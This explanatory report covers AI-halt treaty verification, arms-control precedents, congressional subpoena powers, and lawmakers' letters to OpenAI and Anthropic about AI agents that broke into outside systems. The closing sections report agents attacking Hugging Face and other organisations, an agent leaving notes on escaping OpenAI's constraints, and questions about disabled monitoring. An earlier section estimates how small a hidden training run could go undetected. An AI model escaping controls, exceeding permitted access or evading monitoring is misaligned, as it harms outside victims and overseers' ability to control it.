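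| Satellite images and power use | Large undeclared data centres | Available, as a supplement | Small sites look like ordinary buildings |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and spying | Almost any violation | Some assurance with little preparation | Staff may be loyal or afraid |
| Devices that monitor chips from outside | Whether the work matches what the operator declared | One version might take under two years to design and test | A state could probably get around today's versions |
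| Reporting built into chips | Where a chip is and what it is doing | Two to five years for the best versions | Someone who extracts a chip's secret key can fake its location |

Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, conclude that governments could eventually have six largely independent ways of checking compliance. Governments could soon begin using the three that rely on people. The other three rely on technology, and a determined state could probably defeat them unless much more research is done. The working paper had not been peer reviewed, and it covers only the use of thousands of chips for several months.

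A halt agreed in 2027 would therefore depend mostly on human inspectors, who would have to visit data centres, count chips and question staff, as nuclear inspectors do. Nvidia's promise to make customers run tracking software would help a little, but a government that controlled both the chips and the building would have plenty of time to tamper with the software.

### What could stay hidden

Suppose a government wanted to complete a secret training run in 100 days. The table is based on the same chips as before, with an assumed power draw of about 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling. The last column applies MIRI's estimates of how easily intelligence agencies could find data centres of different sizes.

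| Size of the secret run | Chips needed | Power | Could other countries find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations | About 12,000 | 16 megawatts | Probably |
| 10²⁵ operations | About 1,200 | 1.6 megawatts | Unclear |
| 10²⁴ operations | About 120 | 0.16 megawatts | Difficult |

The smallest of these sites would use less electricity than many large supermarkets. A government could also divide a larger training run among several sites, or spread it over a year and use about a quarter as many chips. The leading developers' biggest runs probably exceed 10²⁶ operations, so a secret project would struggle to match them at first. Such a project would become more dangerous as training methods improved, which is why MIRI also wants to restrict research.

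Neither government would readily let the other's inspectors into a data centre that its military or intelligence agencies use. MIRI's draft allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites, but a government that wanted to cheat would probably do so at one of them. The draft says that large secret government AI facilities probably didn't exist in 2025, but warns that this could change as governments realise what AI is worth.

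The draft is also partly out of date. It focuses on training because, in August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to help much in building superintelligence. METR's later estimates suggest that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's research considerably, so inspectors would also need to monitor ordinary use of existing models, which is far more intrusive than looking for large training runs.

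### A full draft treaty

MIRI's draft is much stricter than the Sanders and Casar bill. It would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the bill's threshold and less than the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model in 2024. Companies could keep running their existing models but could not use more than 10²³ operations to train any one of them further. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who could examine all the code and data. Smaller runs would need no approval.

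Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Countries would have 120 days to gather and register these chips, and would update the register every 90 days. They would have to give two weeks' notice before moving chips. MIRI chose the limit of 16 because that many H100s would need about a week to perform 10²² operations, but two years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴. However, if training methods kept improving threefold each year, after two years the same chips could produce an equally capable model in less than three months.

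A country that suspected cheating could ask for a challenge inspection of a site that the other side has not declared or may be misusing. The host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, and officials could search vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. No country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

The council that runs the treaty would have to approve each challenge inspection by consensus, and its only initial members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this problem by letting a challenge inspection go ahead unless three quarters of its council vote to stop it, though no government is known to have requested one since that convention took effect in 1997. MIRI's partial answer to the veto problem is that both countries would keep gathering their own intelligence, and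 each would presumably treat a blocked inspection as a sign of guilt.

A country accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If that did not resolve the complaint, the other countries could start with diplomacy and sanctions, then disrupt the project. Chips kept in known locations would be easier to disable. Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, wrote in *Time* in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. That threat might deter a small country, but carrying it out against China or the United States could start a nuclear war. The two countries that matter most would therefore comply mainly because each feared that the other would resume racing, or because both feared superintelligence.

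The halt could last for decades. One possible condition for ending it is that researchers have been solving alignment problems successfully for several years. The drafters concede that their treaty would give up the American lead and that governments don't yet have the will to sign it. They suggest starting with transparency measures and adding restrictions later. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, borrowing from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

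### What made earlier bans verifiable

Nuclear test bans worked best where other countries could detect a violation from a distance. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and underwater. It left underground tests legal because instruments could not reliably distinguish small ones from earthquakes, and the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many inspections to allow. Most of the world's nuclear tests took place after 1963, largely underground. A treaty that banned only the training runs inspectors could detect might similarly lead AI developers to use smaller runs.

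In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. American officials later accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit, but estimates from distant earthquake sensors were too uncertain to settle the matter. The treaty took effect only in 1990, after each side had agreed to let the other take measurements at its test sites. Detection from a distance also improved greatly, and in 2006 an international network of sensors detected North Korea's first test, which was smaller than a kiloton. Methods for checking AI chips could also improve if governments funded the work, though methods for verifying nuclear test limits had decades to improve.

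The Biological Weapons Convention is a much worse precedent. It took effect in 1975 without any inspection system. The Soviet Union had helped to draft it, yet was already building a secret weapons programme inside Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organisation. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.

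That history should lower expectations of whistleblowers. Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people, yet nobody with Pasechnik's knowledge came forward for about 15 years. If each person on a secret project independently had a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one of *n* people would do so would be 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 18% for a team of 20 and more than 99% for a team of 500. But many Biopreparat workers knew only their own part of the programme, and informing foreigners was extremely dangerous. MIRI proposes asylum for whistleblowers and their families, which would reduce the risk to people who managed to leave the country.

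Frontier AI projects are easier to monitor than biological weapons programmes, as long as dangerous models require thousands of chips. A biological weapons programme is hard to detect because the equipment that grows a deadly germ can also make vaccines, and it fits into an ordinary building. AI data centres also have legitimate uses, but a frontier project needs a great deal of electricity and thousands of chips, which come from a handful of factories.

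The guidelines from the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering had no inspectors to enforce them either. They ruled out some especially dangerous experiments, such as copying genes from highly infectious organisms. Few laboratories could do this work, the researchers had asked for caution, and the American government could withhold funding from anyone who ignored the rules it adopted afterwards. Governments can't put the same pressure on frontier AI developers, who get their money from customers and investors. Asilomar also did nothing to stop states from working in secret. Soviet scientists attended the conference while the Soviet weapons programme was pursuing the same techniques.

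### What governments have agreed so far

On 22 September 2026 Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that he would not "stifle growth" in AI, and rejected international efforts to regulate it. The next day Sam Altman and Dario Amodei briefed the Security Council. Altman called for common standards for measuring AI's capabilities and risks, rapid incident reports, and secure channels for governments to warn each other. Amodei wanted to begin with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026).

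Both said their companies would slow down if safety required it, but neither is reported to have asked for an international halt. Yoshua Bengio told the council not to accept companies' claims that they were trapped in a race, which he called "the product of choices". The Security Council could not have imposed a halt without the consent of both the United States and China, since each has a veto. Amodei's proposed ban would be easy to sign, because the Biological Weapons Convention already forbids making biological weapons by any method, but it would be as difficult to verify as the convention.

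Trump and Xi agreed on something more modest when Xi visited Washington that week. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with another exchange by November, and a channel for reporting incidents. China's announcement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The American name is misleading, because Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The two governments have not agreed to discuss a ban on superintelligence in the sense Sanders means.

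The incident channel needs domestic rules to work. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said that each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then need to agree on which ones to share. He suggested that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country might qualify. By that standard, Washington might have had to warn Beijing if OpenAI's agents had attacked a Chinese company instead of Hugging Face. But OpenAI did not link its agents to the Hugging Face attack until about a week after the break-in, so the warning would have come late even if the channel had worked perfectly. Congress could help by passing one of the bills that would require incident reports.

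Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech before the next summit that he also expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. This could eventually help with verification, since inspectors from two countries cannot judge a model together unless they agree on the tests, but it would not require either country to stop anything.

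Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to Chinese state media cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Both governments had said that officials would hold a separate session of the new dialogue that month, but it is unclear whether they did.

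The most specific result, as Bessent described it afterwards, was an agreement between the leaders that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That goes further than a statement by President Biden and Xi in November 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But neither government has explained how the other could check compliance, and an outside observer cannot easily tell whether a person or a program chose a target.

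At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen the same day, Trump repeated that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Washington had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced technology days earlier, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened to retaliate. The dialogue could still lead to an agreement. Washington and Moscow agreed to set up their crisis hotline in June 1963, less than two months before they signed the first test ban. But they had been negotiating over nuclear tests since 1958, whereas Trump has ruled out the kind of agreement an AI halt would need.

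### What the Sanders bill would direct the government to seek

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would make it American policy to prevent the development of superintelligence anywhere in the world. Sanders and Casar propose to do this through international agreements, coordination with allies, and policies such as export controls. They do not explain in their summary how other countries would verify an agreement or what should happen to a country that broke it.

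The international goal is also narrower than the halt at home. The summary describes a worldwide effort against superintelligence but does not mention seeking a worldwide pause on advanced AI. Sanders has separately urged Trump to negotiate such a pause with Xi, comparing this to the nuclear arms talks between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. The American pause would begin regardless of what China did. Congress could instead make part of the pause depend on a similar step by Beijing, which would give American negotiators something to offer. Supporters who think the danger is close would object that Beijing could then delay the American halt by refusing to talk.

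Congress could require stricter export controls, but it would have much less power over diplomacy. The president conducts negotiations with foreign governments, and a court would be very unlikely to order him to seek a treaty he opposed. Trump could therefore acknowledge the new policy without acting on it.

A later president who wanted a treaty would normally need two thirds of the senators voting to support it. In 1999 the Senate voted 51 to 48 against a treaty banning all nuclear tests, which the United States had signed three years earlier. Many of the opponents doubted that anyone could verify compliance.

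## How Congress can compel a company to answer

Congress can investigate a developer without the president's cooperation, which a treaty would require. A committee can demand the developer's documents and question its employees under oath, and anyone who defies it may be committing a crime. Committees still get most of their information by asking for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026). Companies often cooperate because they know the committee could compel them to.

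### From a letter to a subpoena

The table shows the usual steps under the rules in force in 2026. The ranking member is the senior member of the minority party on a committee.

| Step | Who can take it | What follows a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Letter from members | Any member of either chamber | Bad publicity at most |
| Request from a chair | The chair of a committee | The chair may seek a subpoena |
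| Voluntary interview | Committee members or staff, if the witness agrees | The chair may seek a subpoena |
| Subpoena for documents or testimony | House: usually the chair alone. Senate: usually the chair with the ranking member's consent, or the committee by a vote | Contempt proceedings or a lawsuit |
| Deposition (private questioning under oath) | Every standing House committee except Rules, and some Senate committees, including Commerce and Homeland Security | Contempt proceedings or a lawsuit, if the committee issued a subpoena |
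| Contempt | The committee recommends it and the full chamber votes | Prosecution, if the Justice Department agrees |

House Democrats were in the minority in August 2026, so they could ask OpenAI for answers but not compel them. They sent the company 23 questions with a deadline of 24 August, according to Stanciuc's *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (2026). A committee chair's letter isn't binding either, but a company that ignores it risks a subpoena. In May, James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, gave OpenAI two weeks to provide a briefing and documents about its executives' potential conflicts of interest, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Oversight chair seeks information from OpenAI's Sam Altman about potential financial conflicts* (2026).

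Many witnesses who speak to a committee in private do so in a voluntary "transcribed interview", according to the law firm Covington's *Congressional Investigations and the Rules of the 119th Congress* (2025). They can decline to answer, but a false statement in a committee's investigation can bring up to five years in prison under 18 U.S.C. 1001, even if the witness was not under oath. The law may not cover a false answer to a letter that members send on their own initiative, because it refers to inquiries that a committee or an office of Congress has authorised.

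A House chair can issue a subpoena quickly. Gibson Dunn's *Congressional Investigations in the 119th Congress* (2025), another law firm's guide, notes that House rules let the majority issue one without consulting the minority, though many committees require the chair to notify or consult the ranking member. In the Senate, only the Homeland Security Committee and its Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations let the chair act without the ranking member's consent. Richard Blumenthal, who co-sponsored S. 2938, chaired that subcommittee until January 2025 and could chair it again.

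Members can also propose subpoenas themselves. In 2025 a House subcommittee approved a motion from Scott Perry, a Pennsylvania Republican, to subpoena Bill and Hillary Clinton and several former officials in the investigation of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, according to The Hill. A few members of the majority can therefore join the minority to force an investigation the chair does not want.

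Depositions suit technical subjects better than public hearings, where members usually get a few minutes each. A committee's lawyers can question an engineer for hours without any member present. The witness can bring a lawyer, and the majority and minority get equal time.

### What Congress may investigate

Congress can investigate private companies because it might legislate about what they do. In 1924 a Senate committee investigating why Attorney General Harry Daugherty had not prosecuted people involved in the Teapot Dome oil scandal subpoenaed his brother Mally, who ran a bank in Ohio, and demanded some of the bank's records. He refused, and the Senate had him arrested. In *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927), the Supreme Court sided with the Senate and called the power of inquiry "an essential and appropriate auxiliary to the legislative function". The Court required only that the information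 could help Congress legislate. An inquiry into AI agents would easily pass this test, since Congress already has several bills on the subject.

Congress's power to compel answers has limits. John Watkins, a labour organiser, told a House committee about his own dealings with the Communist Party but would not name people he believed had left it. The U.S. Supreme Court overturned his conviction for contempt in *Watkins v. United States* (1957) because the committee had not made clear what it was investigating or how its questions were relevant. The Court added that Congress has no power "to expose for the sake of exposure". Two years later, in *Barenblatt v. United States*, the Court upheld a six-month sentence for a witness who had refused to answer plainly relevant questions.

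A committee investigating AI incidents should therefore state its subject on the record and explain how each demand relates to it. Questions about an executive's private life would be much easier to resist. Courts have decided few cases on contempt of Congress, and law professor Jonathan Shaub warned in KIOS's *Republicans say Clintons risk contempt of Congress for not testifying on Epstein* (2026) that cases with little connection to legislation could weaken Congress's power to investigate.

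The subject must also fall within the committee's jurisdiction. The Commerce and Homeland Security committees could both make a good case for investigating the Hugging Face attack. The Senate committee on health, education, labour and pensions, which Sanders chaired until January 2025, could more naturally ask about jobs.

A company normally cannot sue to block a congressional subpoena. To contest one, it has to refuse to comply, then raise its objections when the government prosecutes it or Congress takes it to court. This is because the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause protects members of Congress from lawsuits over their legislative work. In *Eastland v. United States Servicemen's Fund* (1975), a Senate subcommittee had subpoenaed the bank records of a group that ran coffee houses for soldiers critical of the Vietnam War, and the group sued to stop the bank from handing them over.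 The Supreme Court ruled for the subcommittee under the clause, but the lawsuit had already delayed the records for nearly five years.

Courts remain more willing to hear such a case when the subpoena goes to a third party, if the lawsuit does not name members of Congress as defendants. For example, if a committee subpoenaed Irregular's records of the tests, Anthropic or Meta could sue Irregular to stop it from complying.

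### How Congress enforces a subpoena

Under 2 U.S.C. 192, anyone who wilfully defies a congressional subpoena commits a misdemeanour and faces a fine and one to 12 months in jail. "Wilfully" means deliberately, so acting on a lawyer's advice is no defence. A company can't be jailed, and the maximum fine for an organisation for this kind of misdemeanour is generally $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The criminal law therefore threatens a named executive much more than a company.

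Under a second law, 2 U.S.C. 194, the federal prosecutor has a "duty" to take a refusal to a grand jury once the House or Senate has certified it. The Justice Department maintains that it can decide whether to do so. Even a conviction does not give Congress the documents.

Congress can compel a company to answer by suing it. Under 28 U.S.C. 1365, the Senate can ask the federal district court in Washington to order a company to comply with a subpoena. If the company still refuses, the judge can fine it every day until it obeys. The House has no equivalent statute, but courts have let its committees sue. Those cases can be slow. A House committee subpoenaed the former White House lawyer Donald McGahn in April 2019 and did not interview him until June 2021, after a settlement. A company would have fewer arguments for delay, because much of that dispute concerned whether Congress could sue the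 executive branch.

Either chamber of Congress can also have its own officers arrest a witness and hold him until he answers or the current Congress ends. Congress used this power against Mally Daugherty, but neither chamber appears to have used it since the 1930s.

### What a developer could try to withhold

A developer would probably first object that its logs contain trade secrets. No general rule protects trade secrets from a congressional subpoena. The Trade Secrets Act punishes federal officials who reveal confidential business information without authorisation, but the Congressional Research Service finds no indication that Congress meant to subject itself to the act. Courts have also held that a law against public disclosure does not entitle a company to withhold documents from Congress.

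The company would have more reason to worry that members would disclose its secrets. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting, and the Speech or Debate Clause protected him from prosecution. A senator who read out a developer's training methods at a hearing would have similar protection from a lawsuit.

Logs of an attack might also help someone repeat it, which is a good reason to store them securely but not a legal ground for refusing to give them to Congress. The government can classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, so a company's logs would not normally be classified. Even classification probably gives no legal right to withhold information from Congress, although committee staff need security clearances to read classified material.

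Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers about legal advice. In court it does not protect the underlying facts, so it would cover a lawyer's analysis of an incident but not the raw logs. Congress does not consider itself bound by the privilege. Committees decide case by case whether to accept a claim, and usually give considerable weight to a valid one. The Supreme Court made this less certain in 2020 by remarking in *Trump v. Mazars* that people who receive congressional subpoenas have "long been understood" to keep such privileges, but it did not have to decide the point.

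The Fifth Amendment lets people refuse to give testimony that might incriminate them, but the Supreme Court held in *Hale v. Henkel* (1906) that corporations have no such right. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Court added that an employee who keeps a company's records must produce them even if doing so might incriminate him. Sam Altman could therefore refuse to answer some questions about himself, but OpenAI could not invoke his right to keep its logs from Congress.

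Congress can compel an unwilling witness to testify by obtaining a court order that bars prosecutors from using the testimony against the witness. Requesting the order requires a majority vote of the House or Senate, or a two-thirds vote of the committee. This immunity can also ruin a later prosecution. Congress granted it to Oliver North, a White House aide in the Iran-Contra scandal, and an appeals court later set aside his convictions because his testimony might have influenced witnesses at his trial.

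Developers also face lawsuits, including the public nuisance case in California, and might say they cannot discuss matters before a court. The oil magnate Harry Sinclair gave this reason for refusing to answer questions in the Teapot Dome investigation. In *Sinclair v. United States* (1929), the Supreme Court upheld his conviction for contempt and said that pending lawsuits did not limit Congress's right to ask. In practice, a committee may wait or narrow its questions, because a company's lawyers will resist any statement that its opponents could use in court.

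A company could also object that a demand is too broad. The Supreme Court has allowed very broad demands, including a subpoena for "all records, correspondence and memoranda" of an organisation on the subjects under investigation. But a request for every log from every agent could produce more data than a committee's staff could read. A demand for the logs of one incident between two dates would be easier to defend and to use.

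Sometimes a company avoids a contempt citation by winning the political argument. In 1971 the broadcaster CBS refused to give a House subcommittee unused footage from a documentary about the Pentagon's publicity work. The subcommittee voted unanimously for contempt and the full committee agreed by 25 votes to 13, but the House sent the citation back to the committee because members feared intimidating the press. An AI developer that refused to hand over its server logs could not count on the same sympathy.

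### Confidential handling

A committee can take evidence in a closed session. House rules require one if a majority of the committee decides that testimony may "defame, degrade, or incriminate any person", and the committee normally needs a majority vote to release that testimony. Courts sometimes enforce such rules. In *Yellin v. United States* (1963), the Supreme Court overturned a contempt conviction because a committee had not properly considered a witness's request for a private hearing.

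Committees and companies can also agree on redactions, or on a secure room where staff read documents without taking copies. These arrangements protect a company's secrets better than a refusal that ends in a subpoena. Redactions are risky for the committee because the company chooses what to black out. The committee could reduce this risk by having a technical expert whom both sides trust compare the redacted version with the original.

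A company may also need permission to share information about its customers, and employees may have signed nondisclosure agreements. A committee can issue a "friendly subpoena", which a willing witness requests for legal protection. Private contracts generally do not excuse anyone from obeying a subpoena, so an engineer who wanted to describe an incident could do so much more safely.

### Following one request for incident logs

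The Senate's attempt to question the chief executive of Steward Health Care, a hospital company that collapsed, shows how long this can take. A Senate committee subpoenaed the executive, Ralph de la Torre, on 25 July 2024. His lawyers asked for a delay because of the company's bankruptcy, and the committee's leaders from both parties refused. He missed the hearing, and on 19 September the committee voted for both a prosecution and a lawsuit. Six days later, the full Senate unanimously held him in contempt. He then sued the committee, claiming that the subpoena violated his Fifth Amendment rights. That lawsuit was still pending in February 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Contempt Actions in the 118th Congress* (2025).

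The Senate can go to court to obtain documents, as it did in an earlier investigation of Backpage, a classified advertising website accused of helping sex traffickers. In October 2015 the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations subpoenaed records from Backpage's chief executive, Carl Ferrer. The Senate voted 96 to 0 on 17 March 2016 to take him to court. On 5 August a judge ordered him to comply, and on 13 September the Supreme Court rejected his last request for a delay.

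The table applies those times to an imaginary request for a developer's incident logs in 2027.

| Step | Approximate date | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A Senate chair asks for the logs within two weeks | 1 February | The deadline Comer gave OpenAI |
| Negotiations fail and the committee issues a subpoena | 15 March | Assumption |
| The Senate votes to sue | Mid-May | 62 days from subpoena to Senate vote in the Steward case |
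| A judge orders the company to comply | Early October | 141 days from Senate vote to court order in the Backpage case |
| The company's last request for a delay fails | Mid-November | Another 39 days in the Backpage case |

The committee would get the logs after about nine and a half months, and by then the developer might have replaced the models involved. That timeline is fairly short because no senator opposed either contempt vote. In the Backpage case, the court order came ten months after the subpoena.

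The chair's first letter should also ask the company to preserve its records, because evidence can disappear by accident, as the OpenAI agents' first message board did. 18 U.S.C. 1505 makes it a crime to destroy documents in order to obstruct a congressional investigation, but it doesn't cover accidental deletion. A clear request would make it harder for a company to call a later deletion accidental.

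Most disputes end before a judge rules. The House Oversight Committee voted 34 to 8 to recommend contempt for Bill Clinton and 28 to 15 for Hillary Clinton, according to Roll Call's *House committee recommends contempt of Congress for Clintons* (2026). Both agreed to testify shortly before the full House was due to consider the matter. A developer would more likely hand over some of its logs at each deadline and argue about the rest than refuse outright. That could delay a committee longer than a refusal, because other members of Congress are less willing to punish a company that seems to be cooperating.

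### Where enforcement can fail

The full chamber may never vote on a committee's contempt recommendation. In 2023 and 2024, House committees recommended contempt for three people, including Secretary of State Antony Blinken, but the House took no action on Blinken. In the Senate, opponents can normally filibuster a resolution to sue, so a party-line majority might not be enough to pass it.

Congress can also act quickly when both parties agree. The financier Leon Black gave the Oversight Committee a voluntary interview on 26 June 2026 (Berger, *House holds billionaire Leon Black in contempt of Congress*, 2026), but would not answer questions about nondisclosure agreements. He then defied subpoenas for the agreements and for a deposition. The House held him in contempt on 16 September, one day after a unanimous committee vote (Los Angeles Times, *House holds billionaire Leon Black in contempt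 of Congress over Epstein investigation*, 2026). The House vote came 82 days after the interview, but it only sent the case to the Justice Department.

Prosecutors may then decline to act. In 2024 the House held Attorney General Merrick Garland in contempt, and his own department decided not to prosecute him. A later administration can also try to undo a conviction. Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon defied a House committee in 2021 and spent about four months in prison in 2024, but the committee never got his testimony. In February 2026 the Justice Department asked a judge to dismiss the case, according to CBS News' *DOJ asks to dismiss Steve Bannon's criminal charges*.

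Trump's Justice Department might similarly decline to prosecute an AI executive who defied a Democratic committee, though a later administration could still bring charges. For a committee that wants logs soon, the Senate's civil route is better because it does not depend on the Justice Department.

### What the new majority changes

From January, Democrats will be able to issue the subpoenas they could previously only request. They have won at least 258 House seats, according to Scripps News' *Democrats clinch House majority of at least 258 seats, largest since 1992* (2026), up from the 228 counted on the morning after the election. A contempt vote in the House needs only a simple majority, so they could lose 40 of their own members and still win. If every Democrat voted to override a veto, they would need 32 House Republicans to join them, compared with 62 if they had won only 228 seats.

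The new House will have to adopt its own rules, so Democrats will need to renew the authority of committees other than Oversight to take depositions. The House first gave the Oversight Committee permanent deposition authority in 2007 and began extending it to other committees in 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service (2023). Some court decisions suggest that House subpoenas expire with each Congress, and in recent practice the House has reissued them. The Senate treats itself as a continuing body, so its investigations can continue more easily from one Congress to the next.

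An AI investigation would also have to compete with Congress's other priorities. The Los Angeles Times' *'Lawyer up'* (2026) reports that Democratic leaders say lowering the cost of living comes first, and that they plan to investigate the Trump family's business dealings and the conduct of immigration agents. It lists oil, insurance and pharmaceutical companies among the industries that could face scrutiny. A serious AI investigation would need a chair willing to commit months of staff time, and probably some technical experts on loan.

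### What an investigation cannot do

A committee cannot order a company to stop training a model, fine it for an unsafe test or convict anyone of a crime. The Supreme Court has said repeatedly that Congress is not a law enforcement agency. Congress would have to pass a law to halt training.

A subpoena can demand existing documents and testimony, but it cannot make a company run a new safety test. If a developer did not record what its agents did, the committee can only ask employees what they remember.

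An investigation can still change what companies do. For example, Jensen Huang made his promise about chip-tracking software at a Senate hearing. A committee can also publish its findings, refer possible crimes to prosecutors, and recommend conditions for the annual spending bills, such as forbidding the Pentagon to buy models from a developer that hides serious incidents. Trump could veto those bills too, but he would risk shutting down part of the government.

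## What lawmakers have asked developers since the 2026 incidents

Between the end of July and mid-September 2026, members of Congress sent OpenAI and Anthropic at least seven letters about the break-ins. None was a subpoena, so the companies could choose how much to say. Only the first had signatures from both parties. In it, Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, and Delia Ramirez, an Illinois Democrat, who lead the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, asked OpenAI for a briefing (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026).

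The table also includes a request to the Speaker of the House. "None known" means neither side appears to have published a response by early December.

| Date | Who asked | What they wanted | Deadline | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 July | Ogles and Ramirez, as subcommittee chair and ranking member | A briefing from OpenAI | None | None known |
| 10 August | 29 House Democrats | Logs and answers to 23 questions from OpenAI | 24 August | A letter on 31 August, without the logs |
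| 10 August | 22 House Democrats | Logs and answers to 17 questions from Anthropic | 24 August | A letter on 24 August, without the logs |
| 10 August | 19 House Democrats | Hearings, arranged by Speaker Mike Johnson | "Immediately" | None known |
| 2 September | Greg Casar | Full answers from both companies | 15 September | None known |
| 9 September | Josh Hawley, as chair of a Senate subcommittee | Documents and answers to 16 questions from OpenAI | 1 October | A statement to the press |
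| 9 September | Richard Blumenthal | Answers to seven questions from OpenAI | 24 September | None known |

### The House letters and the companies' replies

Casar and Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, led the August letters. The signatures match the counts of 29 and 22 in *US House Democrats seek answers from OpenAI, Anthropic over rogue AI agents*, a Reuters report in Business Standard. MeriTalk counted one signature too many on the letter to Anthropic.

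In the letter to OpenAI, Rep. Greg Casar's office (2026) asked for a timeline, the instructions and scoring rules the models had received, and the models' written reasoning. The members asked how often in the past year a model used inside the company had gone beyond its permitted boundaries, and which of those events OpenAI had disclosed. They also asked whether monitoring had been running, how OpenAI had classified the models under its own safety framework, and whether it had told law enforcement.

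A few questions concerned loss of control more directly. Reuters had reported that an agent left notes on how other agents could escape OpenAI's constraints, and the members asked for every such case. They also asked which internal systems a compromised model could use to influence the training or safety testing of a later model. A list of those systems would show where a misbehaving model could do lasting damage, even if it never attacked another company.

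The most technically demanding question came in a letter from Rep. Greg Casar's office (2026) to Anthropic. The company had blamed operational failures partly because its models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. But Anthropic's own research had found that a model's written reasoning often leaves out what drives its behaviour. The members therefore asked whether Anthropic had tested the explanation another way, such as by rerunning the tests under changed conditions. If a model attacked just as often when it had clear evidence that the target was real, a mistaken belief in a simulation could not fully explain the attack.

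Anthropic answered on the day of the deadline. Casar (2026) replied that it had failed to fully answer most of the questions. According to his letter, the company described follow-up experiments on what the models believed but did not share the results. It also said the safeguards in its public products would have prevented the behaviour in all three incidents. Casar objected that nobody outside Anthropic could check this without the logs. He asked the company to publish a full technical report, as OpenAI had done, and the findings of a METR review that Anthropic had agreed to.

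OpenAI answered a week late and relied largely on published material, including its own August report, the METR and Redwood inquiry, and a conference talk. Those sources already covered much of the timeline, but Casar (2026) listed what was still missing, most of which concerned events beyond the one attack. OpenAI had mentioned "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" in a footnote without describing or counting them. It had not said whether monitoring had been disconnected in earlier tests, or whether it had now found every unauthorised action.

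The last omission soon looked important, because by 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations about agent activity. OpenAI either lacked a complete list when it answered Casar or had one and withheld it.

Neither company released its logs. Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI provided some of the requested logs on 31 August, but Casar complained in a letter two days later that the company had failed to release them. The House members had asked for publication, which both companies had reasonable grounds to refuse because raw logs of an attack can contain working hacking methods and a victim's private data. A request for confidential access would have been harder to refuse, and committee staff could have compared the logs with the companies' accounts.

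On the day of the August letters, Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) asked Johnson to arrange open hearings at which the heads of the largest AI companies would testify under oath. They also wanted testimony from independent experts, and raised job losses as well as the break-ins. Johnson had previously favoured safeguards that did not smother the market "with red tape", and his spokesman had not responded when MeriTalk reported on the letter. The request will be easier to grant in January, when Democrats control the House. Casar sits on the Oversight Committee (Rep. Greg Casar's office, *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses*, 2026). If he stays on it, he could propose a subpoena for the logs himself.

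### The two letters of 9 September

Senator Josh Hawley's office announced that he opened his inquiry as chairman of the Senate Homeland Security subcommittee on disaster management, which gave it more official weight. But his sixteen questions and deadline are not a subpoena, as The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* points out.

Hawley asked why OpenAI had continued testing after it saw signs of rogue activity, and what it had done to keep agents away from personal information. According to Mother Jones, he also asked about every case since the company's founding in which its agents had compromised a test environment or an outside system. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which first reported the investigation, says he requested a wide range of documents about OpenAI's internal policies. He also sought internal communications, which could show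 what managers knew at the time.

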